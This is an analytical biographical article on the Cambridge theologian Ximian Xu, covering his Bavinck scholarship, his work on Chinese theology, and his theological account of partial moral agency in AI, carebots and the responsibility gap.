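# Ximian Xu: Bavinck scholar and theologian of artificial intelligence

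## Who is Ximian Xu, and where has he worked?

Ximian Xu (徐西面), who also publishes as Simeon Xu, is a Christian theologian from Wenzhou, a city on the south-east coast of China. He works in the Faculty of Divinity at the University of Cambridge and is co-director of the Cambridge Centre for Chinese Theology. He has published two books. *Theology as the Science of God* (2022) grew out of his doctoral thesis on the Dutch theologian Herman Bavinck, and *The Digitalised Image of God* (2024) is about artificial intelligence, worship and ethics.

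Xu's field is systematic theology, the study of Christian doctrine as a connected whole. A systematic theologian asks, for instance, how Christian beliefs about creation bear on beliefs about human nature, sin or the church. Xu works within the Reformed tradition, the branch of Protestantism that descends from John Calvin and other sixteenth-century Swiss reformers.

Bavinck (1854–1921) came to that tradition three hundred years later. He and Abraham Kuyper, a pastor and newspaper editor who became prime minister of the Netherlands in 1901, led neo-Calvinism, a late nineteenth-century Dutch Reformed movement that applied Christian belief to all of public and intellectual life. Its members ran schools, newspapers, a political party and a university. Kuyper was its organiser and politician, and Bavinck, its leading writer on doctrine, taught first at the theological school in Kampen and then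 at Kuyper's Free University in Amsterdam.

Neo-Calvinists regard science and technology as proper subjects for theology, so writing about AI is close to a Bavinck scholar's usual work. The two subjects also meet in the doctrine of the *imago Dei* (Latin for "image of God"), the teaching, drawn from Genesis, that human beings are the image of God. This doctrine belongs to theological anthropology, the study of what a human being is in theological terms. Many Christian thinkers have located the image in human reason, and a machine that appears to reason complicates that view. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Understanding AI from a Theological Perspective*, Xu compared God's creation of humans in the divine image with humans' creation of AI in their own.

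### From computing to Bavinck

Ximian Xu grew up in Wenzhou, a Chinese city that both the BBC and the University of Cambridge's *Dr Ximian Simeon Xu* call "China's Jerusalem". He was raised in a pietist house church, a congregation outside the state-registered churches that strongly stressed personal devotion. Before turning to theology, he took a Bachelor of Engineering at Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics in 2011 and a Master of International Trade and Commerce Law at Macquarie University in Australia in 2013, according to *Dr Simeon Xu*, a profile from Edinburgh's Institute for Advanced Studies in the Humanities (IASH). In a 2024 interview, *The Theology and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, Xu recalled that he kept reading theological books, both Chinese works and translations, through the four years of computer science he studied for his engineering degree.

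Xu moved to the University of Edinburgh in 2013 to study theology. James Eglinton became a lecturer in Reformed theology there the same year. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Dr James Eglinton*, Eglinton had written his doctorate on Bavinck at Edinburgh under David Fergusson, who now runs the Cambridge centre with Xu.

Xu earned a Master of Divinity, a Master of Theology and a PhD at Edinburgh. Three of his biographies date the PhD to 2020 but conflict on the master's degrees. Cambridge's biography dates the Master of Divinity to 2013 and the Master of Theology to 2017. The University of Edinburgh's *Dr Ximian Xu* gives 2013 and 2016, and *Simeon Xu*, from the Centre for Technomoral Futures, another Edinburgh institute, gives 2016 and 2017.

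Only the last set of dates is plausible, because Xu arrived in 2013, the year he finished his Australian master's, and a Master of Divinity normally takes three years. Most likely, an early biography mistakenly gave the year he arrived as the date of the first degree, and the true date of that degree (2016) as the date of the second. Later biographies then corrected one date and kept the other. Nobody disputes the 2020 date for his PhD, which was on Bavinck's idea of theology as a science of God with a rightful place in the modern university.

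Xu published steadily while he was still a student. His first two articles appeared in 2017. One compared Bavinck with the twentieth-century Confucian philosopher Mou Zongsan on human nature, and the other discussed the Chinese theologian T. C. Chao's view of Christ. In May and June 2018 he held a fellowship at the theological university in Kampen, Bavinck's old school. He published two more articles in 2019, on Bavinck and Karl Barth, the Swiss theologian who dominated Reformed thought in the century after Bavinck. Xu was therefore writing about human nature, and comparing Dutch and Chinese thinkers, several years before he wrote about AI.

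Xu has also written for Chinese Christians. He is the founding editor of Studies in Dutch Neo-Calvinism, a Chinese-language book series. In February 2022, the American magazine *Christianity Today* published his article on three lessons Chinese churches can learn from Bavinck. His academic term for this work is Sino-Reformed theology, meaning Reformed theology developed from within the Chinese setting.

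### The Edinburgh fellowships

From September 2021 to August 2023, Xu was the Kenneth and Isabel Morrison Post-doctoral Research Fellow in Theology and Ethics of AI, a post shared by the School of Divinity and the Edinburgh Futures Institute. He taught "Theology in the Age of Technology" to undergraduates and "Theology, Ethics and Technology" to postgraduates, as well as courses on the history of science and religion.

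Much of his organising in those two years was for churches. In November 2022 he held a conference on AI in pastoral care, the work of helping people through illness, grief and other trouble. An award from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, supported the conference. In February 2023 he and Michael Fuller ran a workshop on AI and the Christian churches in partnership with the Church of Scotland.

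Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running series of reports on AI and society, then chose an essay of his as one of six winners from more than 50 entries in a competition for early-career researchers. The essay called for religious communities and AI companies to work together. IASH's *Reconsidering Interaction Between AI and Religion* describes his example, the prayers and introductions to the faith that the Church of England has offered since 2018 through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Xu wanted such tools to reflect the pastoral practice of local congregations, which Alexa did not yet do.

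His second fellowship, from January to October 2024, was the Duncan Forrester Fellowship, which the humanities institute (IASH) shares with the School of Divinity's Centre for Theology and Public Issues. The Edinburgh Futures Institute had expected him to start in September 2023, but IASH, which hosted him, gives the later date. His project was called "Watching in Justice: Cultivating Justice in Surveillance Society", which some biographies shorten to "AI Surveillance and Theology of Justice".

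Xu started with dataveillance, which is surveillance through the records people leave behind. Police forces, security agencies and people who monitor their own health all collect such records. Xu reasoned that a person's data probably sits in many places and that an AI system can quickly combine it, giving the watcher a panoramic view of that person's private life and the lives of everyone connected with them. He went further than most discussions would by treating this loss of privacy as a symptom of an unjust relationship between the watcher and the person watched.

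Xu took his idea of justice from Duncan Forrester, the Scottish theologian for whom the fellowship is named. Forrester called justice "a quality of relationship", consisting in the obligation, responsibility and care that bind people together in society and modelled on God's own justice. He also tied injustice to poverty, since poverty exposes what is wrong between us and our neighbours. Xu planned to ask how obligation, responsibility and care could become part of a surveillance system, so that the technology would support a just relationship instead of damaging one.

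This is attractive because it covers cases that a privacy rule misses. A company may have consent from everyone it watches and still owe them something more. But Forrester had in mind people who share a society and can answer to one another, and a police force has a much weaker bond with the strangers on its cameras. Xu posed two research questions, which were who exactly owes care to whom and what an engineer would do about it. It is hard to tell how far he got with them, because Cambridge's list of his publications, whose latest dated entry is a talk from March 2025, has no title on surveillance.

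### Cambridge

Xu joined Cambridge's Faculty of Divinity as a Senior Research Associate in January 2025, after about twelve years in Edinburgh. He is now an Assistant Research Professor, according to the Cambridge Centre for Chinese Theology's *Committees*, which lists both posts in order. Several biographies still give his earlier title, including the Faculty's own and *Dr. Ximian Simeon Xu*, from the International Society for Science and Religion (ISSR). His published biographies list no post at Xiamen University.

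He is associate and managing editor of the Dutch publisher Brill's *Journal of Chinese Theology* and sits on the board of the Global Network for Digital Theology. He also reviews grant applications for Hong Kong's Research Grants Council. Since June 2025 he has been an adviser to AI and Faith, a group that brings religious thinkers into debates on AI, according to the group's *Ximian Simeon Xu*. In March 2025 he spoke on AI, religion and moral responsibility at the Defence Academy of the United Kingdom.

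Three of his books in progress concern AI or the image of God. *The Imago Dei: A Holistic Interpretation* is under contract with Cambridge University Press. A study provisionally titled *A Moral Theology of Artificial Intelligence* will combine Christian virtue ethics and Confucian moral philosophy, in the hope of contributing to an international ethical framework for AI. He is also editing the *T&T Clark Handbook of Artificial Intelligence, Religion, and Ethics* with George Coghill, a computer scientist at Aberdeen. They complain in the Cambridge Centre for Chinese Theology's *Current Research Projects* that studies of AI and religion often concentrate on "sci-fi AI", and they want theirs to deal mainly with systems that people actually use. One of the handbook's five parts includes Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism.

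### The Centre for Chinese Theology

Xu's other main interest is Chinese theology. In 2025 he and Fergusson founded the Cambridge Centre for Chinese Theology with a donation from Lux Mundi, an organisation in Atlanta, Georgia. Fergusson is Regius Professor of Divinity at Cambridge. He was Professor of Divinity at Edinburgh from 2000 to 2021, which covers most of Xu's time there.

The Cambridge Centre for Chinese Theology's *About CCCT* argues that the Centre is needed because Christianity has grown dramatically among Chinese people in China and abroad, while British universities have done little to work with Chinese theologians. Chinese Christians have absorbed Western theology for decades, but little Chinese theology reaches Western readers. The Centre's deliberately broad remit covers the concerns of Chinese Christians, theology written in China and the diaspora, and links between Western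 theologians and those elsewhere in Asia. Luo (2025), in *Cambridge Centre for Chinese Theology To Start Visiting Scholarship Programs*, reported that from October 2025 the Centre would also sponsor academics to visit Cambridge for six months of independent research.

The formal launch was on 2 October 2025. Alexander Chow of Edinburgh gave the main lecture and Xu presented the plans. Naomi Thurston, who studies Chinese Christianity at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, described the afternoon in ChinaSource's *The Global-Theological Vision of a New Generation of Overseas Chinese Scholars*. An audience member pointed out that nobody had yet used the word "Sinicization", the Chinese government's term for its demand that religions conform to Chinese culture and state policy. Thurston thought the omission was deliberate. Many of her colleagues avoid the word in their research because it stands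 for that policy. A centre for Chinese theology has to say what "Chinese" means, and most of these scholars do not want to use the most familiar official definition.

The Centre's funding raises the question of how close it is to the churches. The Institute for Advanced Studies of Chinese Christianity lists the Centre among its "centers & projects". The institute's *2027 China Scholarships in Theology at Oxford* directs applicants to a Lux Mundi address and gives first priority to Chinese citizens with a calling to Christian teaching and scholarship in Mandarin. The Centre's partners clearly hope for scholarship that serves believers, but these ties don't make it a church body. Cambridge's Faculty Board approved the structure and membership of the Centre's management committee in July 2025.

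The Centre held its first international conference, on Chinese ecclesiology (the doctrine of what the church is), from 22 to 24 September 2026. The organisers, who included Xu and Fergusson, noted in the Cambridge Centre for Chinese Theology's *Churches in Global Chinese Communities* that more than 50 million people of Chinese origin live outside mainland China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. They argued that with churches spread so widely, it no longer makes sense to think of "the Chinese church" as one body with its centre in the homeland. Renie Chow Choy lectured on a Cantonese congregation inside an established Anglican parish in London. Shao Kai Tseng of Zhejiang University drew on Bavinck and the Catholic writer J.-M.-R. Tillard to argue that a united church should neither abolish the differences between its members nor merely add them together.

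Xu's position in these debates is clearest in *Beyond Sino-Christian Theology*, another book in progress, which he is editing with Quan Li of Edinburgh. Sino-Christian theology is a movement that began in the late 1980s, mostly among academics in Chinese universities, who practised theology as one of the humanities rather than a task of the church. Xu and Li credit it with much of the growth of theology in Chinese, but they now want work that serves both churches and universities. Daniel Yeung, who directs Hong Kong's Institute for Sino-Christian Studies, told Thurston that the two approaches complement each other, and Thurston agrees that independent inquiry needs a place. Xu had studied a Dutch version of this debate as a doctoral student, since Bavinck also had to explain how a theology accountable to the church could be a science.

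## What did he argue about Bavinck and theology as a science?

In his doctoral thesis, *Theology as the Wetenschap of God*, Xu argued that Herman Bavinck's whole system is coherent once readers see that he regarded theology as a science. He also argued that Bavinck's reasons still justify a place for Christian theology in universities, even secular ones. Xu (2022) kept both arguments in his book *Theology as the Science of God*, published in Germany by Vandenhoeck & Ruprecht.

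Bavinck called theology a science in the sense of the Dutch word *wetenschap*, which covers all disciplined scholarship, including the humanities. Many of his contemporaries still rejected the claim. *Theology not Religious Studies* (2023), an essay in the journal *The Heretic*, explains that Dutch state universities had adopted the University of Berlin's idea of scholarship as an orderly search for objective knowledge, with critical methods to keep out the scholar's preconceptions. Theologians presuppose that God exists and that what he has revealed of himself is reliable, so Dutch modernists concluded that theology was not a science. Parliament had already moved in that direction in 1876. State faculties kept the name "theology" but taught the history and philosophy of religion, and left doctrine to church-appointed professors.

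Bavinck knew the modernists well because he had studied at Leiden, their centre. Xu compares him with several of them, including Cornelis Petrus Tiele, a founder of the academic study of religion. Tiele studied religion as a human activity, whereas Bavinck's subject was God.

### Object and method

Bavinck divided science into visible science, which studies the world that the senses perceive, and invisible science, which studies spiritual things. Xu then identifies what makes theology the science of God in particular. Its object is God as a real being, and it relies on the assumptions, held in faith, that God exists and has revealed himself. The object also determines the character of the science. On Bavinck's view, a theologian can know only as much of God as God discloses, whereas a botanist can examine a plant at any time.

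The method is clearest in *Confessing Faith* (Xu, 2022), an article on church confessions, the official statements of churches' beliefs. Xu quotes Bavinck's definition of dogmatics, the ordered account of Christian doctrine, as "the scientific description of the confession of the church". For Bavinck, God himself is the ground of theology, Scripture is the outward principle by which theologians know him, and the Holy Spirit's illumination is the inward one, so dogmatics is more than tidying up a church's documents. Bavinck refused to call Scripture a "source" because, in Xu's reading, the word made its link to theology sound mechanical. The confession ranks below Scripture, as a guideline. A theologian starts from the confession of one church but has to read it within the history of the whole church.

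At one point in the accepted manuscript of the article, Xu calls the confession the *norma normans*, the norm that governs other norms. Protestants normally reserve that term for Scripture and call a confession a *norma normata*, a norm that Scripture governs. This is probably a slip, since the rest of his discussion ranks Scripture above the confession.

### One Bavinck or two?

For much of the twentieth century, scholars spoke of "two Bavincks" who supposedly contradicted each other. One was the orthodox son of a church that had left the established Dutch Reformed Church, and the other was a modern thinker. James Eglinton, whom the University of Edinburgh lists as a supervisor of Xu's doctorate, did much to overturn this reading. Bavinck constantly described the world, the church and knowledge as organisms. Eglinton argued in 2012 that Bavinck drew this from the doctrine of the Trinity,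 reasoning that because God is three persons in one being, what God creates also shows unity in diversity.

Xu accepts that there is one Bavinck and offers his own account of what unites him. He calls scientific theology the "meta-paradigm" of the system, meaning the model that takes in all its basic features. To show this, he draws a "grammar" of five connected principles out of Bavinck's dogmatics:

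- **Positive revelationalism:** theology starts from what God has actually revealed.
- **Theological organicism:** theology is a living whole, with varied parts that share a common idea and grow towards an end.
- **Critically organic realism:** through the Holy Spirit, what a believer grasps inwardly corresponds to a revelation that exists outside the believer.
- **Dialectical catholicity:** theologians stand in a tradition and also move outwards from it.
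- **Doxological teleology:** the purpose of knowing God is to praise him.

The five principles depend on one another, which is decent evidence that Bavinck's thought was unified, because a deeply divided writer would be unlikely to yield such a set. But the principles are so broad that a reader who thinks Bavinck wavered between his church and modern philosophy could describe both sides of the wavering as "dialectical catholicity".

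Bruce Pass (2023), another Bavinck scholar, raises a more specific problem in *Trinity or German idealism*. He disputes the claim that Bavinck's organic language comes only from the Trinity and not from German idealism, the philosophy of Schelling, Hegel and others. If Pass is right, Xu can still say that Bavinck was consistent, since a consistent thinker can borrow ideas. It would be harder to say, as Xu does, that the grammar proves Bavinck to be a Trinitarian theologian, because one of its five parts would come partly from German idealism.

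Xu also says that no work before his had focused on Bavinck's idea of theology as the science of God. That is fair if he means a book, but *Scientific Theology* (Eglinton and Brautigam, 2013) had already compared Bavinck with the Swiss theologian Adolf Schlatter on theology's place in the university. Other Bavinck scholars now cite Xu's book as part of the new reading, but it has attracted little published criticism. The record for *Theology as the science of God* (2022) in IxTheo, an index of theological literature, lists no reviews.

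### Theology in a secular university

Bavinck's colleagues disagreed about where theology belonged. Lucas Lindeboom, who taught with him at Kampen, wanted the church to train its ministers in its own seminary. Abraham Kuyper wanted theology in a university free from both church and state because of "sphere sovereignty", the principle that each area of life, such as the family, the state or scholarship, has its own authority directly from God. Xu describes Bavinck's position as a middle way, in which theology serves the church but is also a science and should work alongside the other sciences.

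Bavinck even kept the medieval title "Queen of the sciences" for theology. Xu interprets this as a moral and spiritual rule, which is easier to defend than a right to correct physicists. His first reason comes from Christology, the doctrine of Christ. If God made everything through the Logos, the divine Word who became human in Christ, as Christians believe, then whatever any science studies is already connected with theology's subject. His second reason comes from eschatology, the doctrine of the last things. A book review in Modern Reformation reports Bavinck's belief that only one science will remain at the end of history, and that it will know all things in God. The same review notes that Bavinck thought losing theology would badly damage the university.

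Xu concludes from this that theologians in universities today should be humble enough to learn from other disciplines and courageous enough to keep talking about God. He sees them as both theologians and academics, but theologians first. Because theology's authority as Queen is moral, he argues, ethics is the best place for it to engage with the other sciences.

A secular colleague can still object, as the modernists did, that a subject which presupposes revelation is not a science in the university's sense. Bavinck replied that nobody works without presuppositions, since scientists trust their senses, their reason and the order of the world before they have proved anything. He also held that a method has to suit its object, and that if the object is God, a rule against appealing to revelation settles the question before the inquiry starts. Xu adopts this reply and adds that theologians who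 are open about their presuppositions can still learn from colleagues and contribute to their work.

The reply works against anyone who claims to have no assumptions, but it doesn't show that all assumptions are equally well supported. Nearly everyone in a university trusts the senses, and experiments test that trust every day. Far fewer believe in revelation, and it is hard to say what discovery would make a theologian give up that belief. The comparison with law faculties, which also reason from authoritative texts, does little for Bavinck's case, because a lawyer only has to accept that a statute is in force, while Bavinck's theologian has to believe that Scripture is true.

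Bavinck wrote that the church must not become "a debating club or a philosophical society", which raises a question about academic freedom, because a good university is partly both. Xu answers that a confession is genuine only when believers make it with a free conscience. He prefers to speak of "confessing", something Christians do with their whole lives, rather than of a text they have to sign. This view protects scholars from coercion by their church, but it doesn't settle what they should do if their research leads them away from its confession. Universities expect scholars to be free to reach such conclusions.

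### Revelation in nature

How much theologians can discuss with other scholars depends partly on their view of general revelation, the doctrine that God makes himself known to everyone through nature, history and conscience. Bavinck affirmed this doctrine, but Karl Barth feared that people would use it to make a God out of their own culture. In 1934 Barth answered Emil Brunner's defence of natural theology with a pamphlet called *Nein!* ("No!").

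In an essay summarised by the Bavinck Institute (2012), Robert Covolo sided with Bavinck, arguing that God continues to reveal himself both generally and specially, through Christ and Scripture, and that both kinds of revelation are gifts of the Holy Spirit. In "Herman Bavinck's 'Yes' and Karl Barth's 'No'" (2019), Xu tried to use both Bavinck and Barth in what he called a "dialectic-in-organic" approach. Barth's theology is dialectical because it sets God's word against human claims to know him, so the phrase seems to mean that Barth's "no" should act as a check within Bavinck's larger "yes". That would suit a theologian who wants to work with scientists without giving their findings the authority of Scripture. The University of Cambridge also lists a companion article from that year, in which Xu asked whether Barth had used Bavinck faithfully on God's incomprehensibility.

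### Dogmatics and ethics

If ethics is where theology meets the other sciences, Xu needs to show that ethics is still theology. Bavinck had said that dogmatics deals with what God does for human beings, and ethics with what renewed human beings then do, but he called the two members of one organism. The Southern Baptist ethics commission, the ERLC, quotes his warning that separating them risks "depriving ethics of its theological and Christian character".

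In *Gloriously Intertwined*, Xu (2022) argues that Bavinck never fully explained how dogmatics and ethics connect, and he offers an analogy in which ethics is dogmatics with a body and dogmatics is ethics with a soul. They are distinct but together form one living thing, systematic theology, which aims at a flourishing life in the light of God's revelation. Xu believes a theology with this aim deserves its place in the academy.

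The analogy explains why a Christian ethicist cannot just drop doctrine when speaking to economists or engineers. Whether it justifies a university post is less clear. Medicine and economics also aim at human flourishing, but sharing that aim doesn't give scholars a common way to settle disagreements, and the soul in Xu's analogy is the part that secular colleagues don't accept. Gregory Parker took a different approach to the same problem in his Edinburgh thesis from the same year, *Theological thinking and loving* (2022). He criticised earlier scholars for linking Bavinck's dogmatics to his ethics through a single doctrine, and looked for many links instead.

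### Bavinck in China

Xu's first article on Bavinck, *The Dialogue between Herman Bavinck and Mou Zongsan on Human Nature*, compared him with Mou, a leading New Confucian who rebuilt Confucian thought in conversation with the West. Xu (2017) found that their views differed widely. Bavinck defined human nature by its relation to God. He held that human beings are God's image, which has fallen and which only Christ can restore. Mou held that the decree of Heaven is already present within human nature, which is innately good.

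Xu pointed out that Mou had criticised Immanuel Kant's conception of God, which differs from Bavinck's. Kant brought God into ethics as something that moral reason has to postulate, whereas Bavinck began from a God who reveals himself. This distinction removes one obstacle to a conversation but leaves the largest, disagreement over whether people can become good through their own moral effort. *Might Christians and Confucians Actually Agree about Human Nature* (2018), an essay from ChinaSource, starts from the same common Christian worry that Confucians are too optimistic to take sin seriously.

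In 1882 Bavinck wrote about the "scientific calling" of his own denomination. Four years later than his earlier paper, in *The Scientific Calling of the Church*, Xu (2021) drew two tasks from Bavinck for churches in mainland China. The first is to read the historic Reformed confessions in context, extract their principles and write a Sino-Reformed confession of their own. The second is to take up scholarship in public, particularly in universities. This is much harder in China, where unregistered churches are not free to found a university as Kuyper did in the Netherlands.

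Xu was blunter in Christianity Today, where he told Chinese churches that Christian faith is catholic (meant for all people), contextual and public. He complained that many of them have a "pathological theological complex" that treats only Reformed theology as orthodox. He said newer urban congregations import Western confessions and church government, look down on older house churches and sometimes measure all theology against one Western writer, such as the Dutch-American Cornelius Van Til. Xu also thought house churches were right to resist the government's policy of "sinicization" but confused it with the ordinary work of explaining Christianity in Chinese terms, which they therefore neglected.

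Chinese readers had known Bavinck mostly through Van Til and other North Americans. A popular digest of his doctrine appeared in Chinese in 1989, but a second book did not appear in mainland China until 2014. Xu's book series gives Chinese readers another way to learn about the Dutch tradition.

Xu drew the theory behind Sino-Reformed theology from Kuyper. Eglinton (2025), in *Archetypal and Ectypal*, identifies two ideas that Xu took from Kuyper: theology always belongs to a time and place, and it grows organically as it passes through different cultures. Eglinton thought these ideas needed a firmer base, so he added the old Reformed distinction between God's knowledge of himself (the archetype, or original) and human theology (the ectype, or copy). Since every human theology is a copy, Dutch Reformed theology is not the original, and a Chinese version can be just as true. The addition is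 useful because the two ideas explain why theologies differ but not what makes them versions of the same thing.

Eglinton's article appeared in the first of two special issues on Sino-Reformed theology that Xu edited for the *Journal of Chinese Theology*. The same issue includes an article by Christy Wang of the University of Tokyo. According to the Cambridge Centre for Chinese Theology's *Developing the Catholicity of Sino-Reformed Theology*, she found that urban Reformed leaders often appeal to the English Puritans, but use them to support quite different pastoral priorities and attitudes to political conflict. She regards the result as distinctively Chinese. If she is right, some of the churches that Xu accused of copying the West were already adapting what they borrowed.

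## How did he turn to AI, and can a machine be a moral agent on his account?

Xu studied computing in China before he studied theology, and he made AI his research subject when his Edinburgh fellowship began in September 2021. In 2022 he gave a talk on machine morality, *Artificial Moral Agency*, to the Society for the Study of Christian Ethics. His essay for an early-career competition run by AI100, a Stanford project, followed in 2023. Samantha Shorey of the University of Texas at Austin was the only winner, and AI100 chose Xu's essay as one of five others for a collection.

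Xu has explained why theologians in general should study AI. According to the Edinburgh Futures Institute, he thinks that AI challenges traditional views of what a human being is, and that its use in personal and communal life already raises questions about moral responsibility. In his 2024 interview, he said that science and engineering study God's creation, so believers can express their faith through what they learn there. He also warned Asian churches, which he considers ahead of Western ones in using technology, not to neglect what science cannot reach. He does not say in either place why he himself moved from Bavinck to AI.

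### The debate over machine agency

His main article on the subject is Xu (2023), *A Theological Account of Artificial Moral Agency*. He starts from an encyclopedia definition of a moral agent as one that people expect to meet the demands of morality and that can meet at least some of them. An artificial moral agent would be a machine whose actions people can judge morally. Philosophers disagree about whether such machines are possible. John Sullins thinks a robot can be a full moral agent if it is autonomous, acts intentionally and understands its responsibilities, while Richard Spinello rules machines out because they lack human-level consciousness. Xu leaves consciousness aside and asks what kind of thing a machine is, because he believes ethics rests on ontology, the study of what things are.

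Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders made one of the best-known cases for artificial moral agents in 2004. They borrowed the "Method of Abstraction" from computer science, in which an analyst describes a system by choosing a set of observable features, called the "level of abstraction". A car has a price at the buyer's level and a fuel pressure at the mechanic's. Floridi and Sanders thought that discussions of moral agents usually include too much detail about human beings. They chose a higher level, with less detail, and looked for interactivity (the system responds to its environment), autonomy (it can change its own state) and adaptability (it can learn to operate in a new way). A machine-learning system has all three, so they count it as a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil.

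Xu objects that this "computerises" morality. He doubts that observable behaviour shows plainly what is moral, because moral life is more complex than anything scientists model and moral rules can change over time. He also objects that the three criteria mean different things for machines and for people. A learning system may look autonomous to its user, but somebody chose its algorithm and training data and decided when to release it. Frances Grodzinsky and colleagues had already made this point in Floridi and Sanders's terms, arguing that a machine might be a moral agent at the user's level of abstraction but never at the designer's.

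The objection about design is the better one. Every definition leaves details out, so simplifying is not a fault in itself. Xu also reads Floridi and Sanders as equating machines with people, but they argued that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, which is a much weaker claim and harder to refute.

Deborah Johnson's view is closer to Xu's. She and Keith Miller compared a person who opens a door for someone carrying a heavy package with an electronic lock that does the same. The door opens either way, but only the person performs a social act. Johnson allows that computers have "intentionality", because their designers make them ready to respond to inputs in certain ways. But they lack "intendings to act", which come from freedom and explain why two people with the same beliefs and desires may behave differently. She therefore calls computers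 moral entities but not moral agents. They resemble an agent who acts for a client, except that they have no interests or self of their own.

Xu accepts most of this, but complains that Johnson never explains what ties machines to people apart from their usefulness. He prefers Mahi Hardalupas's term "partial moral agent". Hardalupas set four conditions for full moral agency: moral rules must apply to the agent's actions, and the agent must act according to moral rules, be able to follow different rules, and have a moral motive, which means believing that the action or the rule is moral. She calls machines partial moral agents because they currently meet only some of these conditions, chiefly the first three. She did not discuss whether a future machine could meet all four. Xu intends his theology to show why no machine could be a full moral agent.

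### Archetype and ectype

Xu builds his account on the distinction between archetype (original) and ectype (copy), which Eglinton later applied to Sino-Reformed theology. Franciscus Junius (1545–1602) was the first Protestant theologian to draw it, and he called human knowledge of God a true but finite image of God's own. Francis Turretin (1623–1687) applied the distinction to human nature. He wrote that "image" can mean the original in God, in which people are made, or the copy in human beings, which is what people are.

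Bavinck took this further. He held that the whole human being, body and soul, *is* the image of God and does not merely bear it. God never changes, whereas human beings "become", and part of what they should become is morally like God. Xu adds that God's copies imitate his creativity too, although God creates out of nothing and people can only work with what God has already made. He then sets out two syllogisms:

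1. Human moral agency results from God's creation. The moral agency of artefacts results from human creative work. Therefore artificial moral agency differs from human moral agency, because divine and human creation are essentially different.
2. Human beings are God's ectype and imitate his creation. God's creation includes passing morality on to his ectype. Therefore human beings also pass morality on when they create computational artefacts.

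Xu concludes that a machine can be a moral agent, but only partially. On his account, a machine is the ectype of humanity, as humanity is the ectype of God. It has some moral agency because it extends the morality of its makers, but human beings remain responsible for what it does. Xu returned to moral agency in the fourth chapter of *The Digitalised Image of God*.

Both syllogisms have gaps. The one about difference assumes that artefacts have moral agency, which is the point in dispute. It also assumes that a different origin makes a different product, but vitamin C from a factory is the same molecule as vitamin C from an orange. Xu's claim that full artificial moral agency would put human creation on a par with creation out of nothing doesn't follow, because engineers who built a full moral agent would still have made it from existing silicon and electricity.

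The other syllogism depends on people imitating God, and an imitator copies only some features of the original. Xu insists that people cannot create out of nothing, so he has to show that they do imitate God in passing on morality. A potter also imitates God by making things, but nobody thinks the bowl is a moral agent. Xu's evidence comes from the theologian Anne Foerst, who observed that people building intelligent machines tend to take themselves as the model. This supports the modest claim that machines carry human values, which Johnson had already accepted. But carrying human values isn't enough to make a machine a moral agent, because a speed bump carries them too and has no agency.

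Xu's more persuasive reason for calling machine agency partial comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. A moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, whereas a scientific question has the same answer whoever asks it. A woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home cannot hand that decision over as she could a calculation. Xu infers that standardised machines will fail at personal dilemmas because they miss the context. Sparrow's point is more fundamental, because the decision would still be hers even if the machine knew every detail of her life.

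### Robots in pastoral care

Xu applies the theory to "carebots", machines that help to look after people, and derives three principles for using them in churches. He thinks churches should be ready to use carebots because they extend what a minister can do. A system might send people a daily Bible verse suited to their troubles, or to an event such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and leave the minister more time for the dying. But Xu also takes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor the idea that people learn reciprocity, the virtue of giving and receiving well, by looking after one another. He emphasizes the "with" in Paul's instruction to Christians to "weep with those who weep". Ministers who left all their visiting to a machine would lose part of their moral education.

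He also wants churches to recognise what carebots cannot do, since no standard robot will suit every congregation or every grief. He adapts a method from Aimee van Wynsberghe, who works on the ethics of robots in healthcare. She asks designers to build attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity into a robot for one specific setting, and then to compare care with and without it. Xu would add Christian values such as hope, and ask whether people in trouble trust more firmly in God's faithfulness once a carebot is helping. This is probably his most useful proposal, because a church could try it and might find that people's trust does not grow firmer.

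The last principle is that ministers cannot escape responsibility for the care they provide through machines. Xu draws on Robert and Linda Sparrow, who argued in their work on robots for the elderly that tears are sometimes the only fitting response to suffering, and that the tears have to come from someone who shares the same frailty. He also follows Amy Michelle DeBaets, who wants carebots to protect the mutual love between carers and the people they care for. These are good reasons for keeping humans in pastoral care, but they don't settle who is to blame when a carebot does harm.

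### Who answers for the machine?

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a learning machine acts and nobody has enough control over it to take responsibility. Xu claims to close this gap by arguing that a machine is connected to human beings in its very being, as a copy is to its original, so a human agent is always responsible for it.

Matthias's point is about control, though, and the fact that humans made a machine does not give anyone control over it. Parents do not answer for the crimes of their adult children. Suppose a church's system sends a grieving widow a verse about God punishing the wicked. The minister did not choose the verse, the programmers never saw it, and the company had tested thousands of other messages without trouble. All of them are human, and Xu's theory does not settle which of them is responsible. Most people would probably say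 that the minister should have checked the messages or switched the system off. That is sensible, but it depends on what the minister could control. Xu's claim works better as a demand that whoever deploys a machine accept responsibility for it, which would also be a reason not to deploy machines that nobody can control.

Control has become a more pressing problem since he wrote. In a footnote he set aside artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as "fictional" and out of tune with mainstream AI ethics, and elsewhere in the article he praised Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's book against the possibility of human-level AI. Concentrating on the systems people used was reasonable in 2023, but those systems have changed. *Constructing an AI Moral Agent* (2025), a paper for the American Academy of Religion's annual meeting, describes a boom in the use of AI agents and systems that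 already act autonomously in ways that matter ethically. The footnote now looks dated, because Matthias's problem gets harder the more a machine can do on its own.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, takes a firmer position on agency. According to the note, only a human being is "truly a moral agent", because only a human being decides freely, accepts the consequences and can follow the voice of conscience. Its practical advice, that people who use AI for a task are responsible for the power they delegate to it, is close to Xu's. But its reason is more direct, because whether a machine has freedom doesn't depend on who made it or how.

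The Vatican is also more candid than Xu about the responsibility gap. It says that deep neural networks make it hard to tell who is responsible, and that human control may diminish as machines learn more independently. It therefore wants accountability at every stage of a decision. This treats the gap as a practical problem for people to solve, whereas Xu considers it already closed. The two positions may be closer on agency than they first appear, because the Vatican reserves "full moral causality" for persons, and the word "full" leaves some room for partial agency.

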